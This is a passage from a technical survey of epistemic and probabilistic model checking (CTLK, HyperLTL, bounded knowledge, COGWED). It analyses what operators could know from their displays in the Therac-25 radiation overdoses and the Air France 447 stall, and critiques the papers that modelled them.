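A model checker can also save work by skipping orderings of independent actions that don't affect whether the formula holds. Lomuscio and Penczek report that this reduced a model of ten trains sharing a tunnel from more than 2,000 states to 39. It brought almost no benefit for the CTLK properties of the dining cryptographers.

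Belardinelli and colleagues extended MCMAS so that agents remember recent states, and measured the effect on model size and build time. With ten trains, remembering three earlier states raised the number of reachable states from 3,840 to 1.93 billion and the time to build the model from 0.2 to 13 seconds. In a message protocol with four kinds of packet, building the model took 115 seconds with three earlier states, but had not finished after 5,000 seconds with four earlier states. Analysts can therefore include a short memory in the model, but should add it only for the readings that matter.

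The published performance figures for these tools date from 2020 or earlier. Bollig and colleagues' 2026 paper provides an algorithm and a proof of its complexity, but no tool. Anyone choosing a tool in 2026 should first check that its current version still runs the published examples.

### What CTL cannot say

No CTL formula can replace K in every model, as the two aircraft with different lamps showed, because the truth of a CTL formula depends only on the present state and its possible futures. K depends on every reachable state with the same local state, including states on runs that split from the present one earlier. The two-copy method avoids this limit by changing the model so that one run of the doubled system contains two runs of the original.

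Some newer logics compare runs directly. HyperLTL and the more general HyperCTL\* extend LTL and its branching-time relative CTL\* with names for runs. In HyperLTL, an analyst can require that a pilot with perfect recall always be able to tell whether the gear is locked:

¬∃x ∃y (same U (same ∧ locked[x] ∧ ¬locked[y]))

Here "same" means that the lamps agree on runs x and y at the current step. The formula is false if two runs have looked the same so far but differ in whether the gear is locked. This happens with one lamp, because the gear can lock on one run while it stays in transit on the other.

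Neither kind of logic covers the other completely. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014), in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*, compared HyperCTL\* with KCTL\*, which adds knowledge with perfect recall to CTL\*. They found a requirement that each can express and the other cannot:

- HyperCTL\* can require two runs that differ at some step and agree forever afterwards. KCTL\* cannot, because it has no way to follow a requirement along two runs at once.
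- KCTL\* can require some later step at which a fact is false on every run. It does this by requiring an agent who sees nothing but the passage of time to know that the fact is false. HyperCTL\* cannot, because it can relate only a fixed number of runs at the same step.

*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) includes a theorem that appears to contradict this, in which a logic of several runs covers epistemic temporal logic. Bozzelli and colleagues explain that the theorem relies on an extended meaning of "for some run", which allows the logic to introduce new facts as well as choose runs. They also define a logic that covers both the logic of several runs and epistemic temporal logic by adding past operators and the ability to refer to any run at the current step. In this combined logic, "the pilot knows p" is expressed as "p holds on every run whose display has matched the current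 run's display at every step so far".

Common knowledge requires an even more expressive logic, because it can depend on chains of look-alike runs of any length. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) shows that HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge and introduces a logic that can, by referring to sets of runs. Bozzelli and colleagues' comparison assumes perfect recall, so it does not directly apply to the memoryless agents that MCMAS checks.

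## Limiting what the operator is assumed to infer: the Therac-25 analysis

K describes what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the display. It does not describe a person well, because it assumes the operator has unlimited reasoning ability and it cannot represent an operator who is wrong.

The first fault is logical omniscience, the assumption that the operator knows every truth of logic and every consequence of what they know. Suppose a display shows 4,000 kilograms of fuel, a burn rate of 2,400 kilograms an hour and 110 minutes to the destination. The fuel will last 100 minutes, so by the definition of K the pilot knows immediately that it will run out in flight, although a real pilot would have to do the division first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka raised this problem in 1962, noting that a person may know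 one thing without seeing that it entails another.

The second fault comes from the rule that only truths can be known, or Kφ ⇒ φ. The rule holds because every state looks the same as itself, so the operator can never rule out the current state and cannot know anything that is false in it. Philosophers broadly accept this rule for knowledge, but operators in accidents are often sure of something false, which K cannot express.

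*Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, by Halpern and Pucella, compares several general remedies for the first fault. With impossible worlds, the agent also considers some contradictory situations possible, so a logical consequence of what it knows may be false in one of them. With awareness, the agent knows a fact only if it is aware of that fact and the fact is true in every situation it considers possible. With algorithmic knowledge, the agent knows whatever a procedure returns "yes" for. A simpler approach lists what the agent knows in each situation, but the analyst must explain where the list comes from.

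### From the display to a conclusion

Moses and Shamo generate such a list from the display with a short, fixed procedure. The result is their version of bounded knowledge, written K̂. They illustrate it with a pilot on final approach:

| Tier | How the pilot gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Reads it from the display | The flaps are not fully extended; the gear is up |
| Automatic | Sees it at once from the explicit facts | The aircraft is not configured for landing |
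| Deduced | Applies each rule in a fixed set once | The pilot must go around |

If l is the operator's local state, the complete list is d(a(f(l))). The function f picks out the explicit facts, a adds the automatic ones, and d applies the rules, which represent the operator's mental model. Each rule has the form

p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₖ ⇒ K̂φ

Each rule's premises must be explicit or automatic facts. No rule can use another rule's conclusion, so the operator cannot build long chains of reasoning. The formula K̂φ is true when φ is on the list for the current local state.

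The list need not be true or even consistent. If a pilot of the one-lamp aircraft follows the rule "lamp off ⇒ K̂ (gear = locked)", the list contains a falsehood whenever the gear is moving. K̂ therefore avoids both faults of K without a separate belief operator. Like the variable *thinks*, it depends on rules that the analyst must supply. But if φ contains no K, the analyst can replace K̂φ with the display readings that produce it and use an ordinary CTL checker.

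### Sound and adequate knowledge

Moses and Shamo call a system sound if it meets two conditions:

- Every explicit or automatic fact on the operator's list is true.
- For every rule, φ is true in every reachable state where p₁ to pₖ are all true.

They call it adequate if it is sound and the operator always recognises an unacceptable state:

AG (bad ⇒ K̂ bad)

This formula rules out missed bad states, but an operator who always believed that something was wrong would satisfy it. Soundness is therefore also needed, to rule out false alarms.

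At one point Moses and Shamo state a stronger requirement, that K̂ bad must hold in any state that is not guaranteed to be acceptable. This conflicts with soundness when a good state looks the same as a bad one, because the operator would have to raise a false alarm in the good state. Their formal definition drops this requirement. The definition also treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, although a needless pause in radiation treatment does far less harm than an overdose.

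### A test that does not depend on the operator's rules

In a sound system, anything the operator boundedly knows is also known in the standard sense:

K̂φ ⇒ Kφ

The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose K̂φ is true in some state, and take any reachable state that looks the same to the operator.
2. The list depends only on the local state, so φ is on the list in the look-alike state too.
3. If φ is an explicit or automatic fact, soundness makes it true there.
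4. If φ comes from a rule, the rule's premises are explicit or automatic facts, so they are true there. Soundness of the rule then makes φ true as well.
5. So φ is true in every state that looks the same to the operator, which is the definition of Kφ.

It follows that if the operator does not know φ in the standard sense, no sound set of rules can let the operator infer φ. Designers can therefore test an interface by checking whether the machine can reach a bad state in which K bad is false. If it can, no sound and adequate set of rules exists for that interface. Better training in how to interpret the display cannot help, because K does not depend on the operator's rules.

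Training can still help by teaching operators to remember earlier readings, which adds information to their local state, or to follow a procedure that never leads to the bad state.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If K bad is true in every bad state, the analyst can construct a sound and adequate set of rules by writing one for each display reading that indicates a bad state. But a real display might need thousands of rules, and some might require calculations that nobody would do at a glance, so the analyst still has to show that operators could learn and apply the rules.

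### The overdoses in Tyler

Moses and Shamo applied the test to the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so the public record of how the manufacturer developed the software is incomplete. Two overdoses at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, are the best documented because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated them.

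*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident on March 21, 1986. A patient was due to receive 180 rads from an electron beam. The operator typed "x" for x-ray instead of "e" for electron, noticed the mistake and moved the cursor up to correct it. The operator then pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and that the beam was ready, so the operator turned it on. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died three weeks after treatment.

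The cause was a fault in how the software handled corrections. After the operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set the magnets that bend the beam. Leveson and Turner explain that the software checked for corrections only during the first of several delays in that period. A later correction appeared on the screen, but the routine that set the beam did not detect it. A different routine used the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. The machine could therefore combine x-ray beam settings with the electron turntable position.

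Moses and Shamo simplify this by saying that the machine treated the patient according to the original data. Their simplification is enough for studying what the operator could know, but it does not explain the size of the dose. If every part of the machine had followed the original entry, the patient would have received x-rays instead of electrons.

### Two runs that end with the same screen

The model has two agents, the operator and the machine. The operator's local state is what the console shows about the data (none, original or edited) and the machine (not ready, ready or treating). The machine's local state records whether it has data, whether it has received an edit and whether it is ready or treating. At each step, the operator can enter data, edit them, start treatment or do nothing, and the machine can process data, treat or do nothing.

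The fault appears when the operator edits the data in the same step in which the machine processes the original entry. The table compares that run with one in which the machine receives the edit.

| Step | Edit missed: console | Edit missed: machine | Edit received: console | Edit received: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data, not ready | No data | No data, not ready | No data |
| 2 | Original data, not ready | Has the original data | Original data, not ready | Has the original data |
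| 3 | Edited data, ready | Has processed the original data | Original data, ready | Has processed the original data |
| 4 | Edited data, treating | Uses the original data | Edited data, not ready | Has the edited data |
| 5 | | | Edited data, ready | Has processed the edited data |
| 6 | | | Edited data, treating | Uses the edited data |

Both runs end with the console showing edited data and treatment in progress, but the treatment is wrong in only one of them. An operator in the bad state therefore does not know, in the standard sense, that the state is bad. By the test above, no sound and adequate set of rules exists for this console.

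Moses and Shamo proved this by hand. To check it automatically, an analyst could define

bad = edited ∧ ¬processed ∧ treating

where "processed" means that the machine has processed the edited data, and then check the CTLK formula

AG (bad ⇒ K bad)

The model has fewer than a dozen reachable states, so a tool such as MCMAS should find the formula false almost instantly.

This formula concerns a moment when the beam is already on. Since the overdose took less than a second, an operator who recognised the bad state could not have prevented it. A knowledge precondition is more useful:

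AG (console = ready ⇒ K (edited ⇒ processed))

This formula requires that the operator know the machine has processed any edit whenever the console offers the option to start treatment. It fails one step earlier than the formula for the bad state, because "edited data, ready" also appears in both runs.

### An error in the formula for the bad state

Moses and Shamo's description of the bad state in words includes the condition that the operator has edited the data, but their printed formula, ¬processed ∧ treating, omits it. If the operator makes no edit, there are no edited data to process, so every treatment without an edit counts as bad under the formula.

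The impossibility result holds despite the error, because under either formula the missed edit leads to a bad state and the received edit does not. But if an analyst used the printed formula to check automatically whether the machine ever reaches a bad state, the checker could return an ordinary, correct treatment as the counterexample. After any repair to the console, an operator would also have to regard every unedited treatment as failing the adequacy formula.

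### What if the operator remembers the screens?

The memory assumption is a more serious problem for the proof. In their main text, Moses and Shamo say that the operator's local states are the same in the two runs. But the runs in their appendix, shown in the table above, differ in length and in what the console displays along the way. In the proof, the operator's local state contains only the current screen, so it does not record these differences.

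An operator with perfect recall could tell from the sequence of displays whether the machine had received an edit. When the machine receives an edit, the console shows "edited data, not ready" and then "edited data, ready". When it misses one, the console goes straight from "original data, not ready" to "edited data, ready". A hospital could have taught operators to trust "ready" after an edit only if the console had shown "not ready" since the edit. With perfect recall, AG (bad ⇒ K bad) is therefore true in this model, and the impossibility result fails.

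This rule would probably not have worked on the real machine. Leveson and Turner report that whether the software detected an edit depended on when the edit arrived while the magnets were being set, and they mention nothing on the screen that would have shown whether it had been detected. A slightly larger model can represent this by dividing the setting of the magnets into an early phase, when the software checks for edits, and a late phase, when it does not, with the console showing "not ready" in both.

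| Step | Console in both runs | Edit detected | Edit missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data, not ready | Waiting | Waiting |
| 2 | Original data, not ready | Early phase | Early phase |
| 3 | Original data, not ready | Early phase | Late phase |
| 4 | Edited data, not ready | Early phase again, with the edited data | Late phase, with the original data |
| 5 | Edited data, not ready | Late phase | Late phase |
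| 6 | Edited data, ready | Set for the edited data | Set for the original data |
| 7 | Edited data, treating | Correct treatment | Wrong treatment |

The operator now sees the same screens and presses the same keys at every step of both runs, so the impossibility result holds even for an operator who remembers everything.

This model assumes that the phases can vary in length. On the real machine, the software started setting the magnets again only if it detected an edit, so someone who knew the code and timed the delay might have been able to tell whether an edit had been missed. Operators did not know the code, and the manufacturer, AECL, later refused to give it to users.

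MCMAS agents do not remember earlier screens, so a failed check there is not enough to show that training cannot help.

### Repairing the console

Moses and Shamo propose that the console show whether the machine has processed the latest data. They also suggest that an edit should block treatment and turn the "ready" indicator red until processing is complete. They argue informally that the operator would then have sound and adequate knowledge. In the main text they refer to a formal proof, "Theorem 4", but the appendix contains no such theorem.

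If the proposed design reliably blocks treatment until the machine has processed an edit, the bad state is unreachable and the adequacy formula is vacuously true. If the designer adds only the proposed indicator, the bad state remains reachable, but the operator can recognise the danger before starting treatment.

Their model also shows that a new indicator alone may not be enough. At step 3 of the run with the missed edit, the machine has processed the original data, has received no edit and is ready. Its local state is exactly what it would be if the operator had never made an edit. An indicator controlled by that local state would therefore show that processing was complete in both cases. Before changing the display, the designer has to make sure that edits reach the machine:

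AG (edited ⇒ K_machine edited)

Here K_machine is the same modal operator as K, applied to the machine's local state. The formula is false in the original model. AECL's software repair addressed this part of the problem. It made the software check for edits until all the magnets were set, and added a variable to record whether the operator was still editing.

AECL's first response was cruder. It told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch contacts, so that operators would have to re-enter the whole prescription after a mistake (Leveson and Turner). In the model, this removes the edit action, which makes the bad state unreachable but gives the operator no new information. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that AECL's letter explained neither the defect nor the danger.

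The FDA eventually required protection that did not depend on the operator or the software. In January 1987 a different software defect caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. A console that reported every missed edit would not have prevented it. Leveson and Turner report that the FDA then asked for a hardware interlock to keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right position. The final plan also included a circuit to stop the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level.

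The software of an older machine, the Therac-20, contained the same fault, but independent hardware circuits prevented the beam from turning on. When new students at a radiation therapy school in Chicago edited their entries in unusual ways, the fault only blew fuses and tripped breakers. Knowledge analysis can show that an operator has no way to detect a danger, but it may be better for the designer to remove the danger than to display it.

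### What the operator wrongly concluded

The impossibility proof uses only K. Bounded knowledge is more useful for describing what happened next in the first Tyler accident. Moses and Shamo leave those events out because their model ends when treatment starts.

After the overdose, the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54". The dose monitor showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested. The operator pressed a key to proceed, as was usual after a pause, and the machine fired again while the patient was trying to get up. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator could get information only from the console.

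An analyst could represent the operator's reasoning like this:

| Tier | Content | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The machine has paused; it has delivered 6 units | The pause is real, but the dose is false |
| Automatic | The patient has received too little | False |
| Deduced | It is safe to proceed | False |

The dose reading was wrong because the beam had saturated the chambers that measured it. The deduction came from a rule that a pause with a low dose is harmless, which also fails soundness. In K's terms, the operator merely did not know whether it was safe to proceed. K̂ can represent the false conclusion that led to the second exposure, and a checker can search for such cases with

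AG (K̂ safe ⇒ safe)

The rule was reasonable to learn from experience. *The Operator Interface*, a description of the console published with the investigation, reports that malfunction messages were common and that most were unrelated to patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified to having learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

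Better training could have corrected the rule, but not the dose reading. An AECL technician later testified that Malfunction 54 meant the dose was either too high or too low. An operator who knew this would have had good reason to stop, but could not have known from the code alone that the patient had received an overdose.

### What the one-round limit leaves out

Applying the rules for only one round roughly approximates reasoning under time pressure. Suppose a pilot with two gear lamps knows two rules: if both lamps are dark, the gear is in transit, and if the gear is in transit on final approach, go around. When both lamps are dark on final approach, one round lets the pilot deduce that the gear is in transit but not that it is time to go around, because the second rule cannot use the first rule's conclusion until the next round. Most pilots would surely manage both steps.

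The analyst can fix this by combining the rules or by making "in transit" an automatic fact. But the definition doesn't limit how much reasoning the automatic tier can contain. An analyst could put the fuel calculation there, or something far harder, and most of the logical omniscience would return. The model is therefore only as realistic as the evidence that operators recognise those facts automatically.

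The definition also puts no practical limit on how many rules the operator can apply at once. If a failure changes 40 readings and each triggers a rule, the modelled operator reaches all 40 conclusions in the same instant. Moses and Shamo acknowledge that real inferences take time, but they leave open how many a person can make in one round. They also assume that the operator reads the display correctly and that its important information stands out enough.

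They suggest that differences in knowledge might distinguish novices from experts. An analyst could check the same interface with a different set of rules for each group. If the system is adequate with the experts' rules but not with the novices', training could teach the missing rules, or a display could make them unnecessary.

Slower reasoning, such as planning a recovery or diagnosing a fault, requires another kind of model. To plan a recovery, an operator considers what would happen if they took some action, and Moses and Shamo leave such reasoning to future work. Diagnosis can also involve experiments. After the second overdose in Tyler, Hager and the operator repeated the data entry until they could reproduce Malfunction 54. They found that it depended on how quickly they made the correction, which no single screen could have shown them.

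## Measuring how strongly a pilot believes in a stall: Air France 447

Under K, an agent either knows something or does not. A pilot who cannot rule out normal flight does not know that the aircraft is stalling, whether normal flight accounts for one of two possible situations or 199 of 200. *Model checking degrees of belief in a system of agents* (Primiero, Raimondi and Rungta, 2014) extends CTLK with degrees of belief so that this difference can be measured. The resulting logic is called COGWED, short for "computationally grounded weighted doxastic logic", where "doxastic" means "about belief". It is computationally grounded because the degrees come from the possible runs of the system, so the analyst does not have to supply them.

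Chen and colleagues later added group beliefs and a second way to compute degrees of belief. Both papers apply the logic to the crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

### Counting the states that look alike

In COGWED, B<x φ means that an agent believes φ with a degree below x. The other comparisons (≤, =, ≥ and >) work the same way. To compute the degree, take all the reachable states that look the same to the agent as the current one, including the current one itself. In the counting version,

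degree of belief in φ = (look-alike states where φ is true) ÷ (all look-alike states)

In the one-lamp cockpit, the pilot's degree of belief that the gear is locked is therefore 1/2 when the lamp is off and 0 when the lamp is on. A degree of 0 is equivalent to K ¬φ, just as a degree of 1 is equivalent to K φ.

For a group, the count covers only the states that no member can distinguish from the current one, as for distributed knowledge. If the captain and the first officer can see one lamp each and both lamps are dark, each pilot believes to degree 1/2 that the gear is in transit, but as a group they believe it to degree 1.

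The operators can also be nested. Chen and colleagues give the example of two players who each draw a card from a deck of N. If the first player draws card 1, the second player sees a different card and has N − 1 possibilities left for the first player's card. The first player therefore knows that the second believes "the first player has card 1" to degree 1/(N − 1). (Their printed formula has "less than" where it should have "equal to".)

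Giving every look-alike state the same weight follows the principle of indifference. Chen and colleagues trace this principle to Bernoulli and Laplace, and defend it as the choice that assumes the least about the true probabilities. Termine, in *Probabilistic Model Checking with Markov Models Semantics*, objects that in many real situations the states are not equally likely.

### Weighting states by the chance of reaching them

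The second version of COGWED uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each transition depends only on the current state. In Chen and colleagues' example, a machine starts out working, has a 0.1 chance of breaking at each step and stays broken once it breaks. The agent cannot see whether the machine is working or broken. Counting states gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that it is broken, however reliable the machine is.

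After n steps, the chance that the machine is broken is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, but an agent without a clock does not know n. Letting n grow without limit would make the agent certain from the start that the machine is broken, which Chen and colleagues reject as unreasonable. Instead, they give step n the weight (1 − β)βⁿ, where the analyst chooses β from 0 up to, but not including, 1. These weights add up to 1, so the degree of belief is

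(1 − β) Σ βⁿ(1 − 0.9ⁿ) = 1 − (1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β) = 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β)

Chen and colleagues describe β as the weight an agent places on future events. It is easier to interpret as a guess about elapsed time, because these weights describe an agent who assumes the system has run for β/(1 − β) steps on average.

When the agent can see something, the degree of belief in φ is still the weight of the look-alike states where φ is true divided by the weight of all the look-alike states. Suppose a gear in transit has a 0.5 chance of locking at the next step, and a locked gear has a 0.9 chance of staying locked. With the lamp off, the degree of belief that the gear is locked is then 0.5β/(1 − 0.4β).

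| β | Average number of steps the agent supposes have passed | Belief that the machine is broken | Belief that the gear is locked, lamp off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The same dark lamp can support a belief of 0.31 or 0.82, depending on β. Chen and colleagues leave the choice of β to the analyst, who should look for evidence of how long the system has usually been running when the operator checks it.

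Termine instead describes this version as a ratio between the chances of ever reaching the states. By that definition, the agent in the example would fully believe both that the machine is working and that it is broken, since it starts in one state and is certain to reach the other. An analyst should therefore use Chen and colleagues' formula.

### The algorithm and its cost

To check a formula such as B≥0.5 (gear = locked), the algorithm groups look-alike states, as the CTLK algorithm does. It then calculates the share of each group in which the gear is locked. If that share meets the threshold, it marks every state in the group. With one lamp, it marks both "in transit" and "locked".

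The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the formula. The Markov version must also solve a set of linear equations to find the weights, which takes at most cubic time in the number of states. Both versions are still subject to state explosion.

Chen and colleagues tested the counting version on the dining cryptographers. COGWED can express a stronger requirement than CTLK: if one of the others has paid, a cryptographer who did not pay must consider each of the others equally likely to have paid. Their tool, Mc-COGWED, checked this in 0.12 seconds for three cryptographers, 1.2 seconds for ten and 444 seconds for sixteen. The largest model has about 2 × 10³⁰ possible states, but hardly any are reachable, so the 3.3 million transitions in the reachable part are a better guide to what the tool can handle.

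Chen and colleagues tested the Markov version on a chain of states that all look the same. The calculation took 10 seconds for 1,000 states and 26 minutes for 10,000. These times come from prototypes running on mid-2010s computers, and they note that iterative methods are usually faster than the one they tested.

### The accident

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose lift. To recover, the pilot must lower the nose. The French accident investigation authority's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) describes how an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots in charge.

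| Time (UTC) | Event | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Ice crystals have probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects and the pilot flying raises the nose. | Sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:51 | The aircraft has climbed and lost speed. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose. | Sounds continuously |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | Stops after 54 seconds |
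| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. | Starts again |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. | |

A rule meant to prevent false alarms stopped the stall warning while the aircraft was still stalling. The A330's computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, because so little airflow might make the sensors unreliable. The warning could not sound without a valid angle-of-attack reading.

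When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measured speed rose and the angle-of-attack reading became valid again. The angle was still above 35 degrees, so the stall warning returned. On at least two occasions the pilot flying then raised the nose, which was the wrong action but silenced the warning.

### The pilot's belief in the model

Chen and colleagues adapted a Java simulation by researchers at NASA Ames. It records the aircraft's actual temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude, attitude (whether the nose points up, level or down) and thrust. Speed has five possible values, from very low to very high, and most of the others have three. The pilot's local state contains the observed values of all these variables except thrust. An observed value can differ from the actual one if a sensor has failed. The pilot can also see whether the autopilot is on.

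The simulated pilot follows the procedures, for example by reducing thrust when the observed speed is very high. The team started the aircraft in level flight at 38,000 feet with everything working, then injected sensor failures in every reachable combination. This gave about 2 × 10⁸ possible states, of which about 160,000 were reachable. They chose the counting version to represent pilots who do not know how often each component fails.

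They then checked the formula

EF (stall ∧ B<0.05 stall)

which means that the aircraft can reach a state where it is stalling but the pilot believes this to a degree below 5%. The check took less than eight seconds. They found 25 such states, including five in which the degree was below 1.5%. In each of those five, the Pitot tubes are frozen, the speed sensor is faulty, the nose is up and the speed is so low that the warning is silent. For the degree to be that low, at least 66 other states must look the same to the pilot, nearly all of them without a stall.

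Chen and colleagues propose the general pattern

φ ∧ B<δ φ

as a measure of lost situation awareness. It picks out the states where a fact is true but the agent believes it to a degree below δ, a threshold that the analyst sets for each application. The 25 states are not a measure of risk, since a state that the aircraft enters once in a billion flights counts as much as any other.

### What the silent warning does not explain

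The five states reveal a weakness in the design, but they do not explain why the crew failed to recognise the stall. The model assumes that a stall warning always means a stall, so a pilot who hears the warning believes in the stall to degree 1, provided the warning is part of the pilot's local state. It must be part of that state for the pilot to respond to it. By this measure, the real crew was fully aware of the stall during the 54 seconds in which the warning sounded continuously, yet BEA found that neither copilot ever mentioned it.

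BEA suggests several reasons why they may have disregarded it:

- The two brief warnings at the beginning may have made it seem unreliable.
- The flight director, which shows the pilot how to steer, may have been calling for the nose to go up.
- The pilot flying may have thought that the aircraft was going too fast and taken the shaking of the stall for a symptom of that.
- The pilot flying may have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. The protection that normally prevents a stall had been lost with the airspeed readings.

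An analyst could add false warnings to the model. If every genuine warning had one false counterpart that looked the same, the pilot's degree of belief would fall from 1 to 1/2. But the counting method doesn't determine how many false warnings to add, and a crew's distrust of an alarm may not match the alarm's real error rate. Bounded knowledge, K̂, represents this part of the accident better, because the analyst can write down the mistaken rule, such as "a stall warning in turbulence is spurious".

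Another problem is that COGWED agents have no memory beyond their local state, so the modelled pilot forgets the warning as soon as it stops. The real copilots had just heard it for almost a minute, and the BEA believes the captain heard it while approaching the cockpit. A perfect reasoner who remembered the warning and knew about the 60-knot rule would not have taken the silence as a sign that the stall was over.

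The five states also combine two conditions that occurred at different times in the accident. Frozen probes began the sequence, but according to BEA, the three speed displays agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The warning stopped more than half a minute after that, because the stall, not the frozen probes, had brought the measured speeds below 60 knots.

Chen and colleagues say their model is meant to show what COGWED can do, not to represent the accident accurately. Their statement that BEA attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's inexperience is imprecise. BEA's conclusions list a series of events and many contributing factors, including the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed problem.

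### Testing the extra indicator

To raise the pilot's degree of belief, Chen and colleagues propose a visual indicator for the stall warning at low speed readings. They compare it to the warning light for anti-lock brakes that stays on at low speed in some cars. The indicator would divide the states that now look alike into smaller groups, so a stalled state would be grouped with fewer normal ones.

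Whether the light would do so depends on what controls it. Suppose it means "stall warning unavailable" and comes on when the measured speeds are below 60 knots. If the pilots can already read those speeds, any two states that look the same to them have the same measured speeds, so the light is on in both or off in both. It therefore doesn't split any group of states that look the same, and no degree of belief changes. In Chen and colleagues' model, the warning appears to depend on the actual speed instead, so the light would give new information to a pilot with a faulty speed sensor.

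A light that adds no information for a perfect reasoner could still help a real pilot, who may not remember the 60-knot rule or connect it with the silence. In terms of bounded knowledge, the light would make explicit a fact that the pilot would otherwise have to deduce, a benefit that COGWED cannot represent.

A light controlled by the angle of attack would be more useful, but only if it kept working at low speed. BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display and a visual stall indication. It also asked the European regulator to review the conditions in which the stall warning operates at very low measured speeds. This review matters for the other two recommendations because a display that followed the existing 60-knot rule would go blank when the warning went silent.

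An indicator can also pass the test without helping much. Suppose the pilot can't distinguish one stalled state from 24 normal ones, so the degree of belief in a stall is 1/25, or 4%. A light that rules out nine of the normal states raises it to 1/16, or about 6%. With a threshold of 5%, the stalled state no longer matches the pattern, but 15 of the 16 remaining states are still normal flight.

### The same cockpit with more states

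The counting version has a more basic weakness, which is that the degree of belief depends on how finely the analyst divides the states. Take the one-lamp cockpit again and suppose that either of two pumps can move the gear. The analyst decides to record which pump is running while the gear is in transit. The pilot cannot see the difference, but three states now fit a dark lamp instead of two:

| States that fit a dark lamp | Belief that the gear is locked |
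|---|---|
| In transit; locked | 1/2 |
| In transit on the main pump; in transit on the standby pump; locked | 1/3 |
| In transit on either pump; locked on either pump (four states) | 1/2 |

Neither the display nor the gear has changed. An analyst could bring the degree as close to 0 or 1 as desired by dividing one state or the other enough times.

The results for Air France 447 depend on such choices, including the use of five values for speed and three for temperature. In the example of one stalled state among 24 normal ones, merging the normal states in pairs would raise the degree of belief from 4% to about 8% (1/13). The state would then drop out of the 25, and a finer division of normal flight could add others.

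Degrees of 0 and 1 do not have this problem. If φ is true in every look-alike state, it is still true in all of them after the analyst divides some, and the same applies if it is false in all of them. The most dependable result of the study is therefore one that needs no degrees at all:

EF (stall ∧ ¬K stall)

The aircraft can stall without the pilot being able to know it from the display. An analyst who also wants to report degrees of belief should repeat the check with coarser and finer divisions and give the range of results.

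The Markov version avoids the problem if the analyst divides the probabilities correctly among the states. If each pump handles half of all extensions and the gear behaves the same on both, the belief that the gear is locked stays at 0.70 for β = 0.9, however many pump states the model has. But the analyst then needs the transition probabilities, and the counting version was meant to work without them.

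### What 5% means to a pilot

A degree of belief in COGWED describes how strongly the display supports a conclusion, given the model, not how confident a pilot is. To calculate it, a pilot would have to know every reachable state and count those that fit the current display, so COGWED, like K, assumes unlimited reasoning. The study by Chen and colleagues involved no pilots. Researchers could test whether these degrees match pilots' confidence by showing pilots the displays from the 25 states in a simulator and asking how likely a stall was.

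Even if pilots did hold such beliefs, a 5% threshold would not show whether they should act. That depends on the costs of the two possible errors. If failing to respond to a real stall is L times as bad as lowering the nose unnecessarily, a pilot who wants to minimise the expected harm should lower the nose when the degree of belief exceeds

1 / (1 + L)

With L = 99, the threshold is 1%. A pilot whose degree of belief is 1.4% would then have good reason to lower the nose, even though this pilot's awareness counts as lost under the pattern. With L = 4, the threshold is 20%, and a pilot who passed the 5% test could still be right to do nothing. Lowering the nose is also much more dangerous near the ground than at 35,000 feet. An analyst should therefore derive δ from the decision the operator has to make.

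### Other logics of uncertain knowledge

COGWED is one of several attempts to combine knowledge with probability. The table compares it with others that Chen and colleagues and Termine describe.

| Approach | Source of the numbers | Main limitation for checking a display |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster–Shafer belief functions | The analyst, for example from past data | The numbers do not come from the model |
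| Random worlds | The share of possible worlds, much as in COGWED | Handles one agent, and is undecidable in general |
| PFKD45 | Probabilities from the analyst | Has no model-checking algorithm |
| MCK with probabilities, as of the mid-2010s | Transition probabilities | Covers only simple facts about the present or the next steps |
| PCTLK | The share of look-alike states | Depends on how the analyst divides the states |
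| COGWED, counting version | The share of look-alike states | Depends on how the analyst divides the states |
| COGWED, Markov version | Transition probabilities and β | The analyst must justify both |

PCTLK (2013) uses the same ratio as the counting version of COGWED, although its models include transition probabilities. The ratio makes more sense as a degree of belief. Termine's reading of PCTLK formulas as giving the probability that an agent knows something is misleading. With the lamp off, the ratio for "the gear is locked" is 1/2, but the probability that the pilot knows this is 0, because the pilot does not know it in either of the two states.

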